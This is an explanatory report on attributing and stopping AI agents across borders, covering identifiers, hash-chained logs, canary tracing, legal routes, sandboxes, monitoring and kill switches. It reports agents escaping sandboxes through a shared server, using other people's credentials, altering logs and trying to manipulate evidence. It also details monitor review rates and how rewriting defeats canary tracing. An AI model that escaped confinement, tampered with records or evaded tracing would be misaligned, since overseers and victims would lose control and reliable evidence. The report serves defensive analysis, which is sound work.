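A criminal has no reason to attach a real name to an attack. An agent that has left its permitted environment may not identify itself either, even if its operator is honest. The freight agent has a credential for the price list, but it gets into the booking system by another route, where nobody asks for the credential. OpenAI's agents logged in to Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

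Services could encourage agents to identify themselves by treating unidentified agents worse. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested letting unidentified agents in but limiting how many requests they can make, and requiring identifiers mainly where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as in large payments or contact with people. Their later work describes a separate entrance for agents, which a service could make faster and simpler than its ordinary website to attract agents. If a harmful program spread from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance while people kept using the website.

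For this to work, the service has to recognise an agent that uses the interface meant for people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tests to tell people from machines are unreliable, and the tests are likely to get worse as agents improve. Agents that operate an ordinary web browser are particularly hard to handle because, as South notes, they bypass the controls on the interfaces that services build for software. A bank can require credentials from all software that connects to its payment system, but a wiki that lets anyone edit would have to require proof from its human visitors as well.

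Refusing unidentified agents also does not stop an agent that breaks in. The port's booking system was already closed to strangers. Requiring identification is more useful at the other services an agent needs to carry out an attack. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used accounts at four other online services. Requiring credentials at those services might have slowed the agents or made them easier to identify.

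A developer can also sign an agent's traffic at the network's exit, so that the agent doesn't choose whether to identify itself. The signature identifies even a misbehaving agent, as long as its traffic leaves by that exit. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI hadn't intended, so signing at the approved exit might have missed their traffic.

Identifiers should help most when an honest operator's agent goes wrong. The freight agent probably presented a valid signature when it read the port's public price list, shortly before it got into the booking system. The port could compare the times and addresses in its records and have a likely name within an hour. Chan and colleagues give an example in which one agent starts many others, using several providers, to make scam calls. They suggest that identifiers linking those agents to the first one would save investigators time, but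 that the police could probably find the caller without them. Saving a day or two would still matter, because attribution took 48 of the 71 hours in the earlier calculation.

Operators who run published models on their own machines are harder to give identifiers to, because no developer is there to issue them. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free certificates, as a possible template. A similar service would make identifiers easy for small operators to get. But an automatic certificate would show only that someone controls a key or a web address, and a criminal could get one as easily as the freight company.

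A valid credential can also point to the wrong party. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that state-backed groups such as Silk Typhoon already target the credentials that software uses, because these often give broad access for long periods. If such a group stole the freight company's key and signed an attack with it, C's government would have what looked like solid evidence against a company in A. Investigators should therefore treat a signature as only one piece of evidence, and issuers should clearly mark a stolen credential as stolen for everyone who can see it. Companies may not notice a theft quickly because they have so many credentials to watch. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which identities for software and machines outnumbered those for people by 144 to 1.

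An operator could also register an agent honestly and then replace the model behind it. Ramil and colleagues propose to detect this by comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile. This may work for a trading program with a narrow task. For a general-purpose agent, the check would probably either raise many false alarms or miss careful substitutions, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

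### What identifiers reveal about users

An identifier that lets two ports recognise the same agent also lets advertisers, hackers or a government follow that agent from one service to the next. The services an agent visits may reveal a lot about its user even without a name, particularly if one assistant handles that person's shopping, travel and messages. Chan and colleagues worry about whistleblowers and others who would be at risk if their identity were exposed. They add that attackers could use leaked records to find valuable agents and plant harmful instructions on the websites those agents visit. South and colleagues acknowledge that in a system built on OpenID Connect, the login provider could follow agents across many services by itself.

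An issuer could give the agent a different pseudonym at each service. This protects the user, but two ports could no longer tell that the same agent had visited both, which was the advantage of identifiers over API keys. The issuer could still match the pseudonyms, but both ports would have to report to it. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the operator's name and reveals it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators.

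They leave open who may ask for a name and under what conditions, and these questions are harder when the request comes from abroad. C's government might ask because an agent has broken into a port, or because someone used an agent to publish criticism of the government. An intermediary in A would have to tell these cases apart, and doing so would delay legitimate requests too.

### Issuers in other countries

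The mathematics of signatures is the same everywhere, so the port in C can check a signature from A without anyone's permission, but it can't check whether the issuer in A vetted the freight company carefully before vouching for it. An issuer could be careless, or it could knowingly provide false identities for its government's intelligence service. In 2024 Chan and colleagues listed trust in whoever creates the identifier as one of the conditions for relying on it, but they left it to others to work out how to establish that trust.

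Experience with websites gives some reason for caution. In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google to spy on people in Iran, and browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from certification.

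Decentralised identifiers only partly solve this problem. They remove the central registrar, but someone still has to vouch that a particular key belongs to the freight company. Ramil and colleagues themselves assume that attackers can register valid identifiers.

National systems are also developing separately. A 2026 guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where users can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certificates, and a Chinese standards committee is writing national standards for agent identity codes. The United States has no federal law on AI identity. Kurtz and Krawiecka see irreconcilable conflicts between the AI rules of the European Union, the United States and China. Their view may be too pessimistic about identifiers, because many of those rules concern other matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, and because American and Chinese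 experts contributed to the same Singapore principle.

Governments could probably start with just a common format for identifiers, a contact who is on duty at all hours and a deadline for answering. This requires little trust, because the port can use the contact a foreign issuer provides without believing the issuer's claims about the agent's safety. The port can send the identifier and ask the contact to stop the agent. If the agent stops within a few minutes, the port has better evidence than a certificate could provide that it reached someone with control over the agent.

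## How actions are recorded and traced to an operator

If the freight company's agent presents no identifier when it gets into the booking system, the port has to use records to trace it to its operator. The port has records of the traffic and the accounts that the agent used, the host has a customer's name, and the developer has records of sessions, each a series of calls to its model from one customer's account. An investigator has to show that all three sets of records describe the same agent before anyone deletes them.

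### What a log must contain

An ordinary web server logs the time of each request, the address it came from and the page requested. The port can tell from this log that something copied its booking records, but not who set the task or what instructions the agent had. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log with eight fields for every action. The table gives their values for the freight agent.

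| Field | Entry for one action |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes to copy 85 booking records |
| Policy check | The rule "published prices only", its version, and whether the action passed |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact command that the agent's software sent |
| Effects | The port's system returned 85 records |
| Context | The web pages and earlier results that the model had read |
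| Code | The versions of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | The planning agent that assigned the task, and the limits it set |

Recording the proposed and executed actions separately helps when they differ, for example because an agent disguised a command. The delegation field identifies whoever gave the task to the agent that copied the records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and developers may forbid customers to log it. This excludes useful evidence. METR relied partly on the agents' written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and C's government would want the same kind of evidence before it accepted that the break-in was an accident.

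In tests on artificial workloads, a log of this kind added only about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July attack. At 512 bytes each, records of those actions would take up roughly nine megabytes. The full content of what agents read and write takes up far more space, as OpenAI's 50-petabyte search shows.

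Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for actions that a safety rule had checked, every result from the structured log was relevant, compared with about one in 77 results from a plain text search.

Draft standards require less. AIMS, the agent identity scheme that an IETF working group had taken up by September, sets a minimum of seven fields. These include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). An entry showing that the freight agent "read a file" would meet that minimum without identifying whose file it was.

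### Who keeps the log, and for how long

An agent's own log is weak evidence about that agent. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked to confirm an email to a press address, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email, so the firm's claim is false if the server's log is complete. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the click as approval.

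For the freight agent, the best independent record is probably the host's log of network connections, because the agent's traffic has to pass through the host's network. Encryption would hide what the agent copied, but the times and destinations would still show whether the operator had left something out of its own log.

Few laws specify how long these parties must keep such records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers and deployers of these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. An agent that collects freight prices probably does not count as high-risk.

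Developers set their own periods for keeping everyone else's records. OpenAI's standard terms for customers who call its models from their own software have long provided for deletion after 30 days, with some exceptions, and certain customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records of its own agents, up to 54 days after it happened. If a customer's agent had done the same, OpenAI might have deleted the evidence weeks earlier.

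### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can edit a log can falsify it, but a hash chain makes the change visible. A hash function H turns any input into a number of fixed length, and a small change to the input normally gives a completely different number. Each entry in the log stores a value calculated from its own record and the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record of action i, and h(i−1) is the value stored with the previous entry. Each value therefore depends on every earlier record.

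For an example small enough to check by hand, let H(h, r) be the remainder after dividing 31h + 17r by 101, and start with h(0) = 1. The freight agent takes three actions, and the log records how many files it copied each time: 12 price lists, 85 booking records and 4 more price lists. Someone later changes the 85 to 5.

| Entry | Original record | Original value | Altered record | Recalculated value |
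|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 31 × 1 + 17 × 12 = 235, remainder 33 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 | 85 | 31 × 33 + 17 × 85 = 2,468, remainder 44 | 5 | 31 × 33 + 17 × 5 = 1,108, remainder 98 |
| 3 | 4 | 31 × 44 + 17 × 4 = 1,432, remainder 18 | 4 | 31 × 98 + 17 × 4 = 3,106, remainder 76 |

If the forger changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the second value gets 98 instead of the stored 44. Replacing the 44 with 98 moves the mismatch to the third entry, where the calculation now gives 76 instead of 18. If the forger also replaces the 18 with 76, the log is consistent again, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone. But if someone has kept the original 18 where the forger can't alter it, they can compare it with the 76 and detect the forgery.

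This toy function is too weak for real use because a record of 186 would give the same value as 85. Nobody knows how to find two records that give the same value under SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit values. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses SHA-256 in this way and gives operators the latest value so that they can store it elsewhere.

Agents may falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that agents altered some action logs they could reach during the July incident, but the investigators saw no sign that agents changed the source records behind the transcripts. One in five of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in manipulating evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*.

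An operator can leave the latest value with another company, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a 32-byte value on a blockchain after every 100 actions, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. The log is unprotected between publications, which would be about 20 minutes apart at the July attack's average of about 290 actions an hour. Once an intruder controls the whole machine, all new entries are suspect too.

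A blockchain is unnecessary if both sides already trust the same timestamping service, which may be simpler and cheaper. The freight company and the port have never dealt with each other, so they have no such service in common. With either method, the published value only proves that a log has not changed, and somebody in A still has to hand the log over.

A hash chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao therefore treats a complete log and an unaltered log as separate requirements, and would check for missing actions by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator keeps the log on its own systems, others still have to trust the operator, who could have entered false records from the start.

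Hash chains make it easier to keep logs for longer without keeping everybody's data. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions about each action, so an auditor can still check the chain. For the port, this would preserve proof that the agent had permission to do something at 10:05, though perhaps not the text explaining why the agent did it.

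### Tracing an agent that gives no identifier

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face pieced together the July attack from its own logs and from logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. Hugging Face and OpenAI could match their findings because the agents happened to leave the same traces in both places. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such traces on purpose.

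They call it a canary: distinctive content that someone puts in front of the agent and that the developer can later find in its records. It works because the agent has to send what it reads to the model. Chocron and colleagues assign the work to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acting for the victim. In the freight case, it would go like this:

1. The authority puts an unusual reference number on a page of the port's website that the agent is about to read, and notes when the agent reads it.
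2. It sends the number and a narrow time window to every participating developer, because it doesn't know which model the agent uses.
3. Each developer searches the text that its customers' sessions sent to its models during that window.
4. The developer that finds the number gets a list of matching sessions and accounts, with the best match first. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the result to the authority for an investigation or legal proceedings.

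The authority doesn't see the text of unrelated sessions, and operators don't have to register beforehand. The developer learns that someone suspects one of its customers, but must not tell the customer about the request. The developer's knowledge could be awkward across borders, because A's government might be able to force the developer to reveal what C is investigating.

An agent that has already stopped can't read anything new. But Chocron and colleagues also count any text as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window, so the port could use one of the booking numbers that the agent copied. This would work as long as the developer still had its logs and the port knew roughly when the agent had read the number.

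#### How well it works when nobody is hiding

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversational agents, agents that read web pages and an agent that solves hacking exercises. Whenever the reference number reached the model unchanged, a simple text search found it. The search covers only sessions active during the window, so the amount of data to search doesn't grow with the size of the whole log.

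The number doesn't always reach the model, because web agents often strip or summarise a page first. Ordinary stripping left almost all visible numbers intact. Summaries by a language model removed more, but the best-placed numbers still got through over 60% of the time. File names and visible text worked better than hidden parts of the page.

#### How well it works against evasion

An operator can try to avoid being traced by putting a program between the agent and the developer that rewrites incoming text, which removes the reference number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties of the content that remain when the wording changes, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout and subject. A single property, such as an angry caller, appears in many sessions, so the authority picks a secret combination of properties. In the conversation tests, it could choose five from a list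 of 30, which gives 142,506 combinations. The developer reports a match if it finds at least three of the five.

Suppose the operator knows the list of 30 properties but not which five are secret, and can remove any property perfectly. It has to remove at least three of the five to prevent a match. If it removes 15 properties at random, it succeeds exactly half the time, and to be certain of success it has to remove 28. The authority hopes that removing so many would leave the agent with too little information to do its job.

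The measured results were more mixed. In the table, "rewording" means the operator's program paraphrases everything, while "targeted rewriting" means the program has the list of properties and changes each one it detects.

| Test | Properties needed | Found without evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches in unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
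| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches can far outnumber correct ones. If 10,000 unrelated sessions are active during the window, a false match rate of 10.6% gives about 1,060 wrong matches for one right one. A stricter rule for conversations, which requires six of nine properties, cuts the rate to 0.2%, or 20 wrong matches, but finds only 79% of the marked sessions. Human reviewers would need to check the resulting list. It would be irresponsible to suspend every account on it, let alone name an operator to a foreign government. The authority could narrow the list by repeating the process with new properties and keeping only accounts that match both times, although the same unrelated sessions might match twice.

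Targeted rewriting succeeded in most of the conversation tests with five properties. With nine properties, the developer still found 84.7% of rewritten conversations, even though rewriting had doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. In one set of hacking tests, rewriting also cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard every conversation that might contain a match, but in the strictest conversation test this meant discarding 84% of the unmarked ones.

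A stronger model could probably remove the properties with less damage. The hacking agent ran on a small model with nine billion parameters, and a copy of that model did the rewriting. The hacking test also used only 15 exercises and 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches. In two of the three tests, the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

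#### Where it does not work

If an agent moves from one target to the next, the authority has to guess where it will go and place canaries there in advance. If the authority guesses wrong, it finds nothing, though it doesn't accuse anyone falsely. The developer also has to take part, keep logs and answer honestly. Chocron and colleagues exclude dishonest developers from their analysis. That is reasonable for ordinary crime, but it leaves out the case C's government may fear most, in which a developer protects its own country's intelligence service.

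The method can't trace agents on self-hosted models, because no developer has a record to search. In the freight case, the port would again have to rely on the host, payment records and whatever logs the freight company kept. A criminal who knows about canaries has a reason to self-host, although for now that may mean giving up the most capable models.

### The legal route across borders

A developer that finds the right account may still be unwilling or not allowed to give the customer's name to a foreign port. C's police can then request the name through criminal law.

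The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries had joined by 2025, including the United States, Japan, Australia and most of Europe, but not China or Russia. Every member has a contact point on duty around the clock. C's police would first send B's contact point a preservation request, which asks B to have the host save its records without handing them over. B has to preserve them for at least 60 days so that C can prepare a formal request. If B finds that a company in a third country helped carry the traffic, it has to quickly tell C which company, and C's police then have to repeat the process in that country.

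To get the preserved records, C normally needs mutual legal assistance, in which one country asks another to use its own legal powers to collect evidence. C's justice ministry sends a request to B's, officials there check it, and a prosecutor or court orders the host to comply. The convention sets no deadline for this process. When the European Commission proposed faster rules in 2018, it said requests took ten months on average.

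Governments have created several shortcuts. The convention's second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, lets police in one member country ask a company in another directly for a customer's name and contact details. If the company doesn't answer within 30 days, the police can turn to the company's government. That government should try to deliver an order to the company within 45 days, and the company then has 20 days to hand over customer details or 45 days to hand over traffic data. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and at the start of 2025 it had two, from Serbia and Japan.

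The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. It also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign police to send orders directly to American providers. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia are in force. The Act sets no deadline for a response. Foreign orders may not target American citizens, American companies or anyone in the United States. If A is the United States and C is Australia, Australian police cannot use the agreement to get the freight company's records and must request them through mutual legal assistance.

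The EU's e-evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, are the fastest way to get data from a provider. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover cloud hosts, but it is less clear whether they cover a developer that only offers its model through an API.

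The table shows how many actions agents would take within each of these limits at the average pace of the July attack.

| Route | Time | Actions at the July pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU order in an emergency | 8 hours | 2,300 |
| Ordinary EU order | 10 days | 70,000 |
| Second protocol, request to the company | 30 days | 210,000 |
| Second protocol, customer details through the government | 65 days | 460,000 |
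| Mutual legal assistance | About 10 months on average | 2.1 million |

Few attacks would last ten months, so most would be over long before the evidence arrived. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even an eight-hour order would have had to go out within about five hours of the first step to produce anything before the agents gained that access. These routes are useful for establishing afterwards what happened, but preservation requests are the part worth sending immediately.

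Few agent incidents would count as emergencies. The second protocol reserves its emergency procedures for a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. The EU definition also covers threats to critical infrastructure, but only if damage to it would put people in danger, for example by cutting off basic supplies. Copying a port's booking records would probably not qualify under either definition, but shutting down its cranes might.

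Accidents are a further difficulty because all of these routes serve criminal investigations. The Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access covers only intentional acts, so if the freight company never meant its agent to enter the booking system, there may have been no crime. C's police can begin with a reasonable suspicion, but A could refuse further help once the break-in looks like an accident. C would still need the records to confirm that it was one.

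The options are narrower still between the United States and China. The two countries have had a bilateral agreement on mutual legal assistance since 2001, but Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. In 2025, China signed a new United Nations cybercrime convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Companies can move much faster when they cooperate voluntarily, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they compared their findings without waiting for a court. Companies that do business with each other could write such exchanges into their contracts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that meet on a platform with agreed rules from those that meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists. The freight company and the port have no contract, so the port would depend on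 the developer's goodwill. The developer could still suspend the account and ask its customer to contact the port. This would stop the agent sooner and keep the customer's name private for the moment.

### Which model, which operator, which state

Records showing that the agent used an American model don't establish that an American operated the agent, or that the American government had anything to do with the attack. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

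Knowing which model acted is often little help in tracing the operator. Some techniques can identify a model from the way it answers test questions, but Chocron and colleagues point out that this doesn't identify the account, because many customers use the same model. In the July attack, even a correct identification could have misled investigators. Two OpenAI models took part. Most of the activity came from an internal model that no customer could use, but METR estimates that roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. If Hugging Face had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have looked for one of OpenAI's customers.

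An account is closer to the operator, but the account holder may not be the operator. A thief may have stolen the customer's password, a reseller may have bought access for hundreds of other people, or the name on the account may belong to a shell company. Payment records, login addresses and the operator's own logs can help distinguish these cases. Investigators also need to know what the operator told the agent to do. The freight company is the operator whether its agent broke in by accident or on instructions, but C should respond very differently to an accident than to a deliberate break-in.

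Whether a state is responsible is a legal question as well as a factual one. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible by later adopting someone else's conduct as its own. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state must have effective control over the particular operations to be responsible for them, and that general support for the group carrying them out is not enough. By that standard, A isn't responsible for the break-in merely because the freight company has its office there. A might still have failed in a duty to prevent harm from its territory, if such a duty applies to agents, but that is a separate and lesser accusation.

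The three answers can point to different countries. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the model was American and the suspected sponsor was Chinese. In such a case, the rented machines could be in a third country.

Uncertainty also compounds with each step. If C is 90% sure that it has the right account, 90% sure who controls that account, and 70% sure that this person acted for A's government, it should be only about 57% sure that A's government was behind the attack through that account and person. This is a poor basis for retaliation, but C can ask the developer to suspend the account as soon as it is reasonably sure that it has the right one.

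## How developers confine agents and stop them

If an agent runs on the developer's own machines, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer can suspend an account and also controls the agent's computer, network connection and passwords. It can set limits on all three before the agent starts.

Developers usually build these limits in layers, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The agent runs in a closed environment, the network blocks most connections, and the agent's credentials give it access to very little. Software monitors what it does, and a person has the authority to stop it. If three layers each fail independently once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw in something all three depend on, such as a shared server, they fail together about once in a thousand attempts.

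### Isolated execution

The innermost layer is a sandbox, a restricted environment where an agent can run code and edit files without affecting the rest of the computer. If the agent deletes every file it can find, it destroys only its own workspace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes backed by virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run separately on the same hardware.

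An agent in a sandbox can use only the tools that engineers have put there, and building safe versions of those tools is slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stricter security. In August, many projects involving Astra, OpenAI's upcoming model, were still on hold because they had not moved to the new environments.

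The July incident exposed a weakness in sandboxes that share a service. All the agents could reach the same package server, and they used it to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes. OpenAI says it has since reconfigured its systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

Sandboxes also depend on other people's software. During a pause in training in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, partly through unknown flaws in open-source programs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had recognised the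 flaw as a security problem and no new version had been released, so the latest official version still had the flaw.

### Limits on network access

Since October, OpenAI has trained its most capable ("frontier") models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web pages that agents can browse instead. Agents may communicate only with authorised agents. As long as the barrier holds, an agent in this environment can't reach a government website to break into it.

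Agents get less realistic practice from saved pages, which don't change or respond as live ones do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects cutting AI data centres off from the internet to add heavy overhead. It also reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October.

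The freight company can't cut off its agents completely, because they need current prices. It could allow connections only to the ports it wants to compare. This might stop an agent from sending copied records to a storage service elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't prevent the break-in, because the agent could still connect to that port.

A network limit also has to work as intended. In August OpenAI said it had started introducing controls designed so that no single compromised program could open a way to the internet. On 20 September a configuration error still gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI says it will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that it has not described those safeguards.

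### Narrow credentials

An agent that escapes its sandbox can do less damage if its credentials give it access to very little. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, ideally only for as long as the task lasts. OpenAI says it has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force even when nobody is using them.

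Narrow permissions make agents less useful, because an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle has to stop and ask for more access. So companies are tempted to grant broad access at the start, or to add permissions and never remove them.

Least privilege also limits only the permissions the operator grants. Cutting the permissions of OpenAI's agents further would not have invalidated the Hugging Face credentials they found online.

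### Monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. Activation probes, which take the least compute, are small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Another model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something worrying, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a fourth check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

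The probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the reviewing model. If the probes never flag a certain behaviour and each occurrence has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that the model reviews at least one of *n* occurrences is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 51% for 14 occurrences and 90% for 45. Random review is useful for detecting repeated misbehaviour but unlikely to catch a one-off break-in.

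NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI uses the reviewing model without first using the probes in reinforcement learning runs for frontier models. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The reviewing model checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. At that interval, a freight agent taking 100 actions an hour could still take 50 between checks.

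Some misbehaviour is visible only across many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

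OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI has deliberately tuned the probes to miss as little as possible, so they raise false alarms.

The main failure of 2026 was that OpenAI had no monitors for this kind of misbehaviour running on the evaluations where the July incident began. It later replayed the recorded activity through its new system, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is fairly weak evidence that the system works, because OpenAI expanded it after studying that incident. The September case is a better test, and there the monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes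 and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Authority to stop a run

That person acknowledged the alert, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected and that staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after detection.

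OpenAI already had a rule for such cases, which it announced on 18 August. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary would page its safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule either did not cover the September run or did not work.

OpenAI's training guidelines, published at the end of September, call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert. A safer rule would pause the run unless somebody had shown that the alert was false.

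Stopping a large training run for a false alarm wastes time on thousands of costly chips and may delay other teams that are waiting for the result. The people who understand a run best may also be under pressure to finish it. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to counter this pressure by holding the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

### What allied governments advise

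Companies that use someone else's model can't inspect its internal activity, but they can apply most of the other layers. On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", which advises developers, suppliers and operators. It is the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

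The agencies recommend gradual adoption, beginning with low-risk tasks. The freight company might first let its agents read saved price lists, then live prices at one port, and only later request quotes. The agencies also recommend having a person approve high-risk actions and using several overlapping controls instead of one. They gave that advice two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now says the attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

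The agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security standards and testing methods mature. Crowell & Moring mention a technology company whose agent deleted live business data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions forbade destructive commands. A backup the agent can't reach would make such a mistake reversible.

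Reversibility helps a foreign victim less when an agent has copied its data. The port can restore deleted booking records from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of copied ones. Containment is therefore the more important part of the advice for an agent that might get into other organisations' systems.

The guidance isn't binding, though the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it may influence US government purchasing rules. China published its own policy on agents a week later, which combines safety principles with a push for rapid adoption.

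### A shutdown in order

Suppose the developer itself owns the forty freight agents and runs them on its research machines, and one agent has just got into the port.

The developer first suspends the model's access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced on 9 November, for doing this across the company's research machines. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identifier, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room permits the job to continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a member of staff notifies Control Room, which then refuses all the job's further requests. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software uses recently stored permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time.

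OpenAI put the switch there because every request for model output passes through a few central programs, while researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs. If Control Room itself goes down, no requests get through. In mid-November this applied only to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

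If an alert takes 30 minutes, the decision to stop the agents takes another 30, and stopping them takes 35 seconds, forty agents that each take 100 actions an hour can take about 4,000 actions before they stop. Only about 39 of those happen in the last 35 seconds, so cutting the stopping time to zero, as OpenAI intends, would matter much less than deciding faster.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program around the model may continue to run after the model is suspended. This program, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions. If the agent has already started an ordinary program that copies booking records, that program can finish without the model. Staff therefore need to cut the machine's network connection as well as suspend the model.

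They also have to choose the right kind of stop. *Control Channel* describes several that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers in its software for testing models. Draining a task lets work in progress finish. Pausing it prevents new work from starting and can also freeze work in progress. Cancelling ends the task. Draining would be a bad choice here, since the agent could finish its break-in. A pause that freezes work in progress is probably best at first, because it stops the agent without discarding its work and allows a quick restart if the alarm was false.

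The next step is to revoke credentials, including any the agent created or passed to others. The developer can cancel its own keys but not the port's passwords, so somebody has to tell the port immediately which passwords the agent copied.

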